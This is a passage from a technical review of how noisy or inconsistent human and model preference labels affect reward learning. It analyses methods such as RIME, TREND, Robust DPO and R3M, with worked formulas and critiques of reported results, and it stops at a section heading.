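Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research to argue in *Position* that some ratings don't reflect a preference. In 1964, Converse reported that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Later studies found that people often form an opinion only when asked for one, and that the question's wording affects it. For example, people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate.

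The paper places ratings on a spectrum from no information about the rater's values to a great deal, and divides them into four types:

| Type | What the rating reflects | Typical sign | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion; the rater answers because the task requires it | Very different scores for the same item | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot from whatever stands out | Scores change with the wording | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
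| Measurement artifact | Confusion or a fault in the task | A high score for an obviously broken answer | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | A view that the rater actually holds | Scores stay similar across times and wordings | Use it for training |

Developers can look for these signs by repeating items, rewording them, reversing the order of the answers, or comparing items that involve the same value. Repeating items is cheapest. In the paper's example, repeating 5% of a 10,000-item task adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. None of these checks would detect people who interpret "helpful" differently from one another if each person is consistent.

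Ghafouri's team looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets. In one of them, PRISM, people scored chatbot answers during conversations. The team found 44 cases in which the same person had rated the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at both 87 and 54, perhaps because the answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

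The researchers selected these 44 cases because the scores differed, so the breakdown can't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM. Their classification also depended on whether they could think of a reason to hold a preference. They could think of none for greetings, but the rest of the conversation may have affected how people rated a greeting. The overall frequency is also uncertain, because the main analysis found differences of at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs of near-identical items, while a robustness check with the same similarity threshold found them in 55% of about 44,000 pairs.

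In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, annotators' ratings of the two prompts differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. In four other pairs, the researchers considered one prompt clearly worse, and 7.9% of the ratings put it more than 15 points below the milder one.

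Whether the reactor prompts are equivalent is debatable. Annotators rated one about 15 points lower on average, so the wording may have suggested a real difference in danger. For the pair about public facts on executives at a bank, only 5% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

To measure how inconsistent each PluriHarms annotator was, Ghafouri's team grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. They then calculated

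$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's scores within a theme}}{\text{expected variance for random prompts rated by the same annotator}}$$

A ratio well below 1 means the annotator gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme. The team split the annotators at the median and found that the more consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average. The correlation between an annotator's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

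According to the paper, filtering out the inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by over 13 points. But the 13 points are the difference between the average ratings of the consistent and inconsistent halves. If both halves contribute equally to the overall average, removing one shifts it by only about 6.6 points. For the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and counted a majority of scores above 50 as a verdict of harmful. Compared with draws from all annotators, 17 prompts changed verdict when they drew only from the consistent half, and 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The paper doesn't explain how these counts lead to 18.6%.

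A larger problem is that the ratio doesn't measure whether people change their minds. Suppose two people rate five prompts about weapons, two serious and three mild. A strict rater gives them 90, 90, 80, 80 and 80, while a permissive rater gives them 90, 90, 20, 20 and 20. Both give 10 to each of five harmless prompts on another theme. The ratio for the weapons theme is then about 0.02 for the strict rater and about 1.4 for the permissive one. The permissive rater would count as highly inconsistent, although each might repeat their scores exactly if asked again.

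This could explain part of the link between inconsistency and permissiveness. It also means the filter might remove a real minority view that many prompts on an alarming subject are harmless. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the link as evidence that unstable judgements make the combined ratings too permissive, but their data also fit a stable disagreement about where harm begins.

The team found that race, political views, age, education and income barely predicted an annotator's inconsistency, so the filter is unlikely to remove mainly people from one demographic group. But the analysis included only 97 annotators, and a small group could still lose many of its members. People who share a minority opinion also needn't share a demographic background. The paper leaves open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

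A fairer test would be to repeat the same prompts after a week or two, as the paper recommends for important datasets. A permissive rater who gives the same scores both times has a stable view and would pass, while someone who rates the same greeting 10 and then 100 would not.

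## Detecting and correcting wrong labels while an agent trains

A neural network trained on partly wrong labels usually fits the regular patterns in the data first and memorises individual errors later. Partway through training, a wrong label tends to have a larger loss than a right one, because the network has learned from other examples to predict the opposite answer. Many methods for handling noisy data therefore train only on the labels with small losses.

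Detecting wrong labels is harder in reinforcement learning. A simulated walking robot may have to learn from 500 labels, which gives the reward model little chance to find the pattern before it starts memorising. The data also keep changing as the robot discovers new movements. The reward model predicts poorly on clips of a new movement, so even correct labels get large losses, and a strict filter would discard labels that the agent needs. The filter's mistakes also build up, because a wrong label that gets through shifts the reward model used to check the next labels.

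### How RIME sorts labels

*RIME*, by Cheng and colleagues, adds a filter to PEBBLE. Before each update of the reward model, the filter decides whether to use each label, set it aside or reverse it. It measures the KL divergence between the label and the reward model's prediction. For a label that picks one segment, this equals the ordinary loss,

$$D = -\ln P$$

where $P$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the labelled choice. The divergence is 0.11 when $P$ is 90%, 0.69 when it is 50%, and 2.30 when it is 10%.

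The lower threshold comes from a short argument. Suppose that no correct label has a loss above $\rho$. The model then gives every correct choice a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, and the opposite choice at most $1 - e^{-\rho}$. A reversed label must therefore have a loss of at least $-\ln(1 - e^{-\rho})$, which is approximately $-\ln\rho + \rho/2$ when $\rho$ is small. Any label with a smaller loss is safe to use. RIME adds some tolerance to this bound:

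$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\ln\rho + \alpha\rho + \beta_t\, s$$

- $\rho$ is the largest loss among the labels that the filter used at the last update. Nobody knows which labels are correct, so the accepted ones stand in for them. It starts at infinity, so RIME accepts every label in the first round.
- $\alpha$ is 0.5, as in the argument above.
- $s$ is the standard deviation of the divergence across labels. New behaviour makes the losses vary more, which raises the threshold and protects correct labels on unfamiliar clips.
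- $\beta_t$ starts at 3 and falls steadily to 1, so the filter is lenient at first and stricter later. (It is unrelated to the simulated teacher's rationality constant.)

The upper threshold is fixed at $3\ln 10 \approx 6.9$. A label exceeds it when the reward model gives the labelled choice a probability of less than 1 in 1,000. RIME reverses these labels and trains on them. It leaves labels between the two thresholds out of the update, but stores them and checks them again next time.

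Suppose a teacher chose segment $A$ over segment $B$, and the reward model gives $A$ a probability of 20%. The label's divergence is 1.61. If $\rho$ is 0.5 and $s$ is 0.3, the lower threshold early in training, when $\beta_t$ is 3, is $0.69 + 0.25 + 3 \times 0.3 = 1.84$, so RIME uses the label. Once $\beta_t$ has fallen to 1, the threshold is 1.24, so RIME sets the label aside. If $A$'s probability later drops to 0.05%, the divergence rises to 7.6, and RIME changes the label to $B$.

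In the experiments, the lower threshold settled at 0.97 on Walker and 0.71 on Button Press, which correspond to probabilities of 38% and 49%. By the end of training on Button Press, the filter was therefore rejecting almost every label that contradicted the reward model, which helps only if the reward model is mostly right.

RIME's other component, the warm start, is meant to give the reward model a better starting point. After its exploration phase, PEBBLE keeps the policy but resets the network that estimates future rewards, and the reward model starts from random values. A reward model trained on a few noisy labels can then undo what the policy learned while exploring. RIME trains the reward model during exploration to predict PEBBLE's built-in reward for novelty, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, then keeps the policy, the reward model and the network that estimates future rewards. The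 novelty reward doesn't measure success at the task, so the filter's first judgements may still be poor.

### What the filter gains and what it costs

The researchers tested RIME with B-Pref's mistake teacher, which flips labels at random. At a flip rate of 0.3, they also compared it with other ways of handling noisy labels, all added to PEBBLE. The figures for Walker and Quadruped are the true reward per episode, and those for the robot-arm tasks are success rates:

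| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| Mean absolute error loss | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
| Truncated cross-entropy loss | 548 | 234 | 36% | 20% |
| Dropping the largest losses | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

For comparison, RIME scored 959 on Walker with perfect labels, so its filter did no obvious harm when there was nothing to remove.

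Label smoothing, the 95% confidence target that Lee's team had tried in B-Pref, again made little difference, probably because it softens right and wrong labels equally. The two alternative loss functions reduce the influence of labels with large losses, and a later section explains how they work. Dropping the labels with the largest losses did nearly as well as RIME on Quadruped and Button Press. But the share of labels this method dropped rose gradually to 30%, the true flip rate, which RIME doesn't need and a real developer wouldn't know.

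RIME's components depend on one another. On Walker, adding only the warm start to PEBBLE raised the return from 431 to 483, and adding only the two thresholds raised it to 457, but adding all the components raised it to 741. On Button Press, where labels were far more plentiful, the thresholds alone raised the success rate from 22% to 65%. Reversing labels also helped. Without the upper threshold, the success rate was 51% instead of 80%. None of the fixed lower thresholds the researchers tried got above 468 on Walker or 65% on Button Press.

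The table's results required extra labels. With 500 labels on Walker, RIME scored 909 at a flip rate of 0.1, 806 at 0.2 and 493 at 0.3. The 741 in the table took 1,000 labels. The Hammer runs used 80,000 labels at a flip rate of 0.3 and 20,000 at low rates. By the earlier calculation for near-even pairs, going from 20% to 30% errors requires about 2.3 times as many labels, which fits the Walker results fairly well.

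Adding labels helps little at higher flip rates. With 40% of labels flipped on Walker, RIME scored 498 with 1,000 labels and 555 with 10,000. The extra labels contained more than enough information to make up for the higher flip rate. The filter probably limited the score, because it checks labels against a reward model that the errors have already distorted.

When more than half the labels are wrong, a filter that assumes most are right would push the reward model the wrong way. Some real datasets seem to have this many wrong labels. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels contradicted the benchmark's reward on 60% and 55% of pairs in two datasets of a simulated robot hand handling a pen. The labelers may have had good reasons to disagree with the benchmark's reward, but a filter still could not recover that reward's preferences from their labels.

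### Letting reward models check one another

A reward model that picks its own training labels can reinforce its own mistakes. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains three reward models that pick labels for one another. Each model starts from different random weights and sees the labels in a different order. In every batch, the first model selects the 60% of labels with the smallest losses, and the second model trains on them. The second selects for the third, and the third for the first. On a hammering task with 40% of labels flipped, this worked better than training each model on its own selection, though self-selection still beat PEBBLE without label filtering.

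About 80% of the labels TREND kept in this test were correct. So from 100 labels, 40 of them wrong, it kept roughly 48 correct and 12 wrong ones, removing 70% of the errors and 20% of the correct labels. Huang's team say the share kept should ideally match the estimated proportion of correct labels, which is 60% when 40% are flipped. Performance fell when the share was too high or too low.

TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations of each task. The policy first learns to imitate them, then keeps learning from them alongside its own experience. On Button Press with 40% of labels flipped, PEBBLE failed completely. Selection among the three models reached a success rate of about 40%, and adding one demonstration raised this to about 90%. PEBBLE with the same demonstration avoided total failure but did much worse than TREND, so TREND needed both the selection and the demonstration.

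A demonstration helps because it contains information that doesn't depend on the labels, and a rough reward formula can help in a similar way. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) starts from such a formula and uses preference labels to correct it. Performance held up with 10% of labels wrong but dropped when the errors were severe, since only accurate labels can correct a flawed formula.

Filtering also works for evaluative feedback (praise and blame). *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) uses a classifier to find suspicious feedback and correct it, which worked better than only removing it. But when the classifier's training data also contained errors, the version that only removed feedback performed much worse. As with RIME, the filter's accuracy is limited by whatever it uses to judge the labels.

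### Errors that depend on what the segments show

RIME and TREND did well against flips that strike every pair with equal probability. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when the errors follow a pattern. They replaced the constant flip rate $\varepsilon$ with a probability $N(A,B)$ that depends on the two segments, and defined several kinds of error:

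- **Similarity noise** is likelier when the segments look alike. One version is $N = \min(1,\, 1/d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between the two recordings of states and actions. Another measures distance between compact descriptions of the segments, which a separate network (a variational autoencoder) has learned to produce.
- **Magnitude noise** depends on how much the segments differ in one feature, such as the average force at the robot's joints. If $\Delta$ is the difference, $N = \sigma\big(\log(1+|\Delta|)\,\text{sign}(\Delta)\big)$.
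- **Margin noise** falls on the pairs for which the current reward model predicts the most similar totals. At a flip rate of 20%, the program reverses the labels of the 20% of pairs with the smallest predicted gaps.
- **Hybrid noise** ranks pairs by a weighted average of the reward model's uncertainty and either similarity or magnitude, then flips the labels at the top of the ranking.

The formula for magnitude noise conflicts with the paper's assumption that the order of the segments doesn't matter. With a difference of 3, it flips the label with 80% probability if the more forceful segment comes first and 20% if it comes second. It therefore doesn't represent a teacher with a systematic bias against forceful movement.

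Li's team tested RIME on Walker, Quadruped and HalfCheetah, a running robot, with 10% to 40% of labels wrong and five runs for each setting. They also tested it on three robot-arm tasks. They repeated the experiments with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, which have no filter. SURF generates extra labels from its own reward model, and RUNE encourages the agent to explore where the reward is uncertain.

On HalfCheetah, the kind of error made a large difference to RIME. The table gives the average final return:

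| Error type | RIME, 30% wrong | PEBBLE, 30% wrong | RIME, 40% wrong | PEBBLE, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 473 | 466 | 309 | 234 |
| Similarity (recordings) | 381 | 399 | 270 | 231 |
| Similarity (descriptions) | 369 | 490 | 212 | 239 |
| Magnitude | 440 | 307 | 114 | 135 |
| Margin | 182 | 322 | 2 | 188 |
| Hybrid of margin and recordings | 295 | 514 | 0 | 280 |
| Hybrid of margin and descriptions | 433 | 440 | 251 | 344 |
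| Hybrid of margin and magnitude | 403 | 356 | 79 | 56 |

RIME did slightly better than PEBBLE, which trained on every label, when labels were flipped at random. When 40% of the labels were wrong and the errors fell on uncertain pairs, RIME learned almost nothing, while PEBBLE still made some progress. The ranking reversed in a similar way on the Hammer task. With 20% of labels flipped at random, RIME's average return was 2,616 and PEBBLE's was 1,608. When the same share of errors fell on similar recordings, RIME's average return dropped to 1,066, while PEBBLE's was 2,023.

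Results on the other robots are more mixed. Across all error types and rates, PEBBLE's average return was higher than RIME's in 19 of 32 settings on HalfCheetah, but only 11 on Walker and 4 on Quadruped. Li and colleagues compare RIME with the best of the three unfiltered methods and report that RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. The final returns in the paper's tables give lower figures of 81%, 50% and 28%. Even these overstate the weakness of filtering, because the best of three highly variable averages will often be high by luck.

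RIME also handled some patterned errors better than random ones. On Button Press with 40% of labels wrong, its return was 2,907 with magnitude noise and 1,238 with random flips. Li's team think RIME may learn to treat labels on pairs with large forces as unreliable. The hybrid with magnitude noise looks more harmful partly because the researchers tried several weightings for each task and error rate and apparently selected the most damaging. The other two hybrids used equal weights throughout.

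Results from different papers are also hard to compare. With 30% random flips and 1,000 labels on Walker, Li's team measured a return of 363 for RIME, about half the 741 reported in the original RIME paper. PEBBLE scored 535 in the same setting. Even when the errors are purely random, RIME's advantage on Walker is therefore less certain than the original results suggest.

### Why patterned errors get through

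Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and 100 of the pairs show a robot dragging one foot. If the errors are random, about 10 of these 100 pairs are labeled wrong and 90 are labeled right. The reward model learns from the 90, and the other 10 get large losses. But if the teacher can't see the foot and gets all 100 pairs wrong, no correct labels contradict the errors. The reward model fits them as easily as any other regular pattern, so their losses become small. If someone else later labels such a pair correctly, a filter that looks for large losses will flag the correct label and may reverse it.

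RIME's filter misses margin noise for a different reason. When the reward model gives each segment about a 50% chance of being preferred, the divergence is about 0.69 whichever segment the label favours. This is below the thresholds of 0.71 and 0.97 that RIME settled on, so the filter accepts both right and wrong labels. Training on these labels then moves the model's predictions towards the segments they favour. Errors would do little harm if the segments were equally good, but early in training the model can also give probabilities near 50% for segments that differ greatly.

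The same reasoning suggests why similarity noise was often milder when the researchers measured distance between the recordings. Clips with nearly the same states and actions usually earn nearly the same reward, so getting their order wrong does little harm. The compact descriptions, by contrast, can place clips close together even when their rewards differ. On Walker with 40% of labels wrong, RIME scored 360 with similarity noise based on the recordings and 120 with random flips.

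Li's team also tried to defeat RIME by flipping the labels whose false versions would have the smallest divergence, which requires knowing the true answers. On HalfCheetah with 40% of labels wrong, this attack reduced RIME's return from 309 to 26. On Walker, however, RIME did better with these errors than with random ones at every error rate. This is probably because a false label has a small divergence from a fairly accurate reward model's prediction mainly when the two segments are close in quality, so the attack mostly flips the labels that matter least. TREND also relies on small losses, and its three models could all learn the same pattern from the same teacher. Li's team didn't test TREND because they found no public code.

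Developers who know where a teacher is likely to go wrong can allow for it. For similarity noise on Walker, Li's team tried removing the most similar pairs before RIME trained on the rest. When they removed a share equal to the true error rate, the agent consistently did better than with RIME alone. When they instead kept only the least similar half, which doesn't require knowing the error rate, the agent still did better with 30% or 40% of labels wrong. Both methods require someone to identify the kind of error first, for example by having a second person check a sample of labels.

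Discarding labels can also waste information when the errors come from particular people. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) points out that a teacher who always gives the opposite of the right answer is as informative as a perfect one, once the program knows to reverse the labels. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps conflicting labels and trains several reward models on them, and a further component decides how much weight each model gets for a given clip. This approach suits teachers who want different things, because a filter might mistake their disagreement for carelessness.

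### The mistakes of language-model teachers

Li's team suspected that models that judge images also make patterned errors. They asked three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, to compare images from two tasks. In CartPole, a cart has to keep a pole upright, and in Soccer, a robot arm has to move a ball into a goal. They then trained agents on these labels, and on labels with the same share of random flips:

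| Task and model size | Wrong labels | Return with model's labels | Return with random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 7 billion parameters | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole, 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole, 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer, 7 billion | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer, 32 billion | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer, 72 billion | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The smallest model's CartPole labels were nearly as inaccurate as coin flips, yet the agent learned far more from them than from correct labels flipped at random at the same error rate. Most of the errors were on pairs of images in which the pole leaned at similar angles, so the labels were still reliable when one pole was clearly closer to falling. An overall error rate can therefore make a teacher look much worse than it is.

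The comparison is suggestive at best. With the two larger models, CartPole agents did better with random flips, but each of those results comes from a single run. No agent solved Soccer with either kind of label. Some of the models' errors in Soccer were also unrelated to similarity. In one image, the ball was already in the goal, but one model described it as out of view.

*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) also found errors in 20–30% of such labels. Huang's team measured an error rate of 36.4% for Gemini 1.5 Flash on a drawer-opening task. On that task, an existing method that trains directly on such labels succeeded about 20% of the time, or 40% with one demonstration, while TREND succeeded about 90% of the time. But on Button Press and Hammer, where up to half of Gemini's labels were wrong, TREND also performed poorly.

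Methods designed for random errors may be of limited use when a vision-language model provides the labels. The mean absolute error loss raised PEBBLE's success rate on Button Press from 22% to 71% when labels were flipped at random. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) applied the same loss to a vision-language model's preference labels and found that it helped only slightly. The paper suggests that ambiguous questions were a bigger problem than wrong labels, which fits Li's finding that errors cluster on similar images.

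Another option is to send doubtful labels from a small vision-language model to a more reliable teacher. ROVED, the method in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, sends some of the labels whose divergence falls between RIME's two thresholds, up to a quarter of each batch, and uses the teacher's answers to improve the small model. On eight robot-arm tasks, it matched PEBBLE with 50–80% fewer labels from the reliable teacher, and choosing pairs this way worked better than choosing them at random. But when the reward model rates the two options in a pair about equally, the label's divergence will usually be below the lower threshold. ROVED then accepts the label without checking it, even though vision-language models seem to make most of their mistakes on such close pairs.

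## Training losses that allow for wrong preference labels

A developer can train on all the labels, rather than filter out suspicious ones, by using a loss that accounts for labeling errors. Several of these losses require an estimate of the flip rate, and available estimates for real preference datasets differ widely.

### How noisy preference datasets are

The 73% agreement rate between InstructGPT's contractors isn't enough to tell whether they disagreed because of mistakes or because their preferences differed. If every comparison had one right answer and the contractors made independent mistakes, each of them would be wrong about 16% of the time, because $0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$. But agreement would also be 73% if the contractors never made a mistake and were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly divided on the other 54%.

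*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* gets its estimates from Cleanlab, an open-source tool that looks for wrong labels. Cleanlab flags a label when a classifier trained on other examples confidently predicts a different one. The results for five datasets were:

| Dataset | Who supplied the labels | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1.44% |
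| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 47.77% |

A flag means only that a classifier's prediction differs from the label, and the prediction may be wrong. The two high figures may also be partly a side effect of the method. The paper's reward model scores single answers, and its 321,600 samples from HH-RLHF amount to about two for every comparison. If each chosen answer was labeled good and each rejected answer bad, then a bad answer would be labeled good whenever an annotator correctly picked the better of two bad answers, and a classifier would reasonably flag it. The paper doesn't describe this conversion, but the explanation fits the pattern in the table, since each answer has its own score in the three datasets with few flags.

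Other methods produce very different figures for HH-RLHF. The trained reward model in *SEAL* disagreed with 26% of the human labels. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) used a loss that flagged 1.2% of the labels as suspicious. None of these figures directly measures the flip rate.

### Losses that assume a known flip rate

Let $P$ be the probability that the model gives to the labelled choice. The ordinary loss is $-\log P$, and its derivative with respect to the reward gap has magnitude $1-P$. As with DPO's weighting, labels that contradict the model, including wrong ones, therefore have the strongest effect on the reward gap.

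Christiano and colleagues reduced this pull by assuming that 10% of answers were random. Half of all random answers are right by luck, so their assumption amounts to a flip rate of 5%. For a general flip rate $\varepsilon$, the loss and its pull are

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P)\big], \qquad \text{pull} = \frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,P(1-P)}{\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)P}$$

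The pull approaches zero as $P$ does, because a slip becomes the likelier explanation for the label.

Label-smoothed DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, trains the policy towards a probability of $1-\varepsilon$ for the labelled answer instead of certainty:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log P - \varepsilon \log(1-P)$$

With label smoothing, the pull is $1-P-\varepsilon$, which turns negative once $P$ exceeds $1-\varepsilon$. This keeps the policy from becoming overconfident, but it doesn't undo the effect of flips. Smoothing by 0.2 has the same effect as a second round of flips. In the earlier example, where flips had already shrunk the fitted reward gap from 2.20 to 1.05, smoothing shrinks it to 0.59.

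Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan designed Robust DPO (2024) to remove the effect of flips on average. Let $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ be the ordinary losses for a label in favour of $A$ and one in favour of $B$, and let $\tilde\ell_A$ and $\tilde\ell_B$ be the corrected losses. If the teacher meant to choose $A$, the recorded label is $A$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and $B$ with probability $\varepsilon$. The corrected loss should average out to the ordinary loss for the intended label, whichever one that was:

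$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\tilde\ell_A + \varepsilon\,\tilde\ell_B = \ell_A, \qquad \varepsilon\,\tilde\ell_A + (1-\varepsilon)\,\tilde\ell_B = \ell_B$$

Multiplying the left equation by $1-\varepsilon$ and the right one by $\varepsilon$, then subtracting, gives

$$\tilde\ell_A = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_A - \varepsilon\,\ell_B}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Suppose the flip rate is 0.2 and the model gives $A$ a probability of 90%. The ordinary losses are 0.105 for a label $A$ and 2.303 for a label $B$, and the corrected losses are −0.627 and 3.035. If the teacher meant $A$, the average corrected loss is $0.8 \times (-0.627) + 0.2 \times 3.035 \approx 0.105$, which equals the ordinary loss for an error-free label. The equations hold for every pair and every model, so the corrected loss is unbiased whenever $\varepsilon$ is right and the flips are random.

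These losses treat individual labels very differently. *When Human Preferences Flip* compares their pulls, which come to the following at an assumed flip rate of 0.1:

| Loss | Pull at $P$ = 5% | Pull at $P$ = 50% | Pull at $P$ = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Flips mixed into the prediction | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Label smoothing | 0.85 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Robust DPO | 1.08 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
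| Mean absolute error | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Robust DPO gives every label, including wrong ones, a larger gradient weight than standard DPO does, and relies on the correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones. This works if many labels bear on the same comparison, but most pairs in a language-model dataset have only one label. The gradient weight never falls below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so the loss for such a pair has no minimum, and a flexible policy can keep raising the probability of a wrongly preferred response relative to the other. The developer has to stop training early or constrain the policy in some other way.

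RIME tested two alternative losses on robots. One is mean absolute error, shown in the last row of the table, which equals $1-P$, has a pull of $P(1-P)$ and needs no flip rate. The other is truncated cross-entropy, which keeps only the first few terms of the series $-\log P = (1-P) + \tfrac12(1-P)^2 + \dots$, so its pull lies between those of mean absolute error and the ordinary loss. With both losses, the model also learns slowly from correct labels that strongly contradict its predictions, such as labels on a movement it has never seen.

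### Wrong guesses and flip rates near one half

With unlimited data, both Robust DPO and the mixed-in loss turn an observed share of labels $q$ into a fitted preference of $(q-\hat\varepsilon)/(1-2\hat\varepsilon)$, where $\hat\varepsilon$ is the assumed flip rate. In the running example, 74% of labels favour the better option and the true flip rate is 0.2:

| Assumed flip rate | Fitted preference | Fitted reward gap |
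|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 0.2 (correct) | 90% | 2.20 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 3.89 |
| 0.26 or more | 100% | no limit |

Guessing too low a flip rate leaves some of the shrinkage in place, but a guess that is too high is more dangerous because the correction then exaggerates real preferences. Suppose 61% of people honestly prefer a detailed answer and 39% a brief one. A developer who used Cleanlab's 39% as the flip rate for HH-RLHF would treat the whole minority as mistaken and fit a preference of 100%.

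Robust DPO is of little use when the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is near one half, even when the flip rate is known exactly. The difference between its losses for the two possible labels is the ordinary DPO difference divided by $1-2\varepsilon$, which is zero at a flip rate of one half. Each label's influence is therefore 1.7 times as large at a flip rate of 0.2, five times at 0.4, and fifty times at 0.49. The loss is still right on average, but the estimate varies so much that, by the earlier calculation, a flip rate of 0.49 can require about 2,500 times as many labels.

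### R3M gives every label its own error term

R3M, the method of Bukharin's team, doesn't need a flip rate, but it assumes that wrong labels are rare. Each label $i$ gets an error term $\delta_i$, which the method adds to the reward gap $g_i$ between the labelled choice and the alternative. A large $\delta_i$ can account for a label that contradicts the learned rewards without changing those rewards. If the terms were free, they could account for every label and the reward model would learn nothing, so R3M penalises their size:

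$$\min_{r,\,\delta}\; \sum_i \Big[-\log \sigma(g_i + \delta_i) + c\,|\delta_i|\Big]$$

The constant $c$ lies between 0 and 1 (the paper writes it as λ). Penalising the absolute value, as in the statistical method called the lasso, sets many of the terms to exactly zero. Training then alternates between two steps:

1. With the reward model fixed, set each error term to $\delta_i = \max\big(0,\; \log\tfrac{1-c}{c} - g_i\big)$.
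2. With the error terms fixed, take a gradient step on the reward model.

The first step is a single formula, so R3M costs hardly more than ordinary training.

Suppose $c = 0.6$ and the model's reward for the labelled choice is 3 lower than for the alternative, which gives the labelled choice a probability of about 5%. The error term is $-0.41 + 3 = 2.59$, which raises the probability to 40% and lowers the label's pull from 0.95 to 0.6. In general, the pull is the smaller of $1-P$ and $c$, so R3M is equivalent to ordinary training with a cap on each label's influence. A label with a large error term still affects training, whereas RIME would set it aside or reverse it.

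The paper proves that $s$ corrupted labels among $n$ add on the order of $s/n$ to the squared error of the learned rewards, for problems with finitely many states and actions and bounded label errors. But the proof uses a penalty equivalent to $c = 1$, at which the formula in step 1 makes every error term zero. The theorem therefore shows that ordinary training tolerates a few bounded errors, but not that the error terms help.

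The evidence that they help comes from experiments. Bukharin's team trained three simulated robots with ten random seeds per setting. Two of their simulated teachers resemble B-Pref's myopic and stochastic ones, with a temperature $\tau$ that raises the stochastic teacher's error rate. The third reverses the pairs in each batch with the largest true reward differences. The table gives returns as a fraction of what an agent trained on the true reward earned, first with the ordinary loss and then with R3M:

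| Teacher | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic, $\tau = 1$ | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.79 / 0.92 | 0.62 / 0.69 |
| Stochastic, $\tau = 3$ | 0.79 / 0.89 | 0.53 / 0.66 | 0.36 / 0.65 |
| Myopic, discount 0.3 | 0.69 / 0.79 | 0.77 / 0.82 | 0.52 / 0.54 |
| Clearest 6% of pairs reversed | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.19 / 0.29 |
| Clearest 12.5% reversed | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.15 / 0.19 |
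| Clearest 25% reversed | 0.09 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.26 | 0.08 / 0.16 |

R3M had the higher average in 26 of the paper's 27 settings, though many of the differences are smaller than the variation between seeds. Neither loss performed well when the teacher reversed the labels on the clearest quarter of the pairs. The researchers chose hyperparameters by the true return, which a developer without a reward formula couldn't measure. This may favour R3M, which has an extra hyperparameter to tune.

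For language, Bukharin and colleagues added the error terms to DPO and trained Llama 2 7B on human comparisons of dialogues and summaries. They then used Claude 3 Sonnet to compare the trained model's answers with those of the model before DPO. They report that, across three seeds, R3M raised the win rate from 57.2% to 63.5% on dialogue and from 60.0% to 62.3% on summaries. Two simpler methods each did about as well on one task. SLiC-HF, a different preference loss, reached 62.6% on dialogue. Training DPO twice, and dropping pairs with a small learned reward difference before the second run, reached 63.2% on summaries but took twice as much compute.

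R3M gave non-zero error terms to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels, and Claude agreed with these labels less often than with the rest. This suggests that many of them are doubtful, but the number of non-zero terms also depends on $c$. Lowering $c$ to 0.3 would give an error term to every label to which the model assigns a probability below 70%.

### Dr. DPO changes the weights of whole pairs

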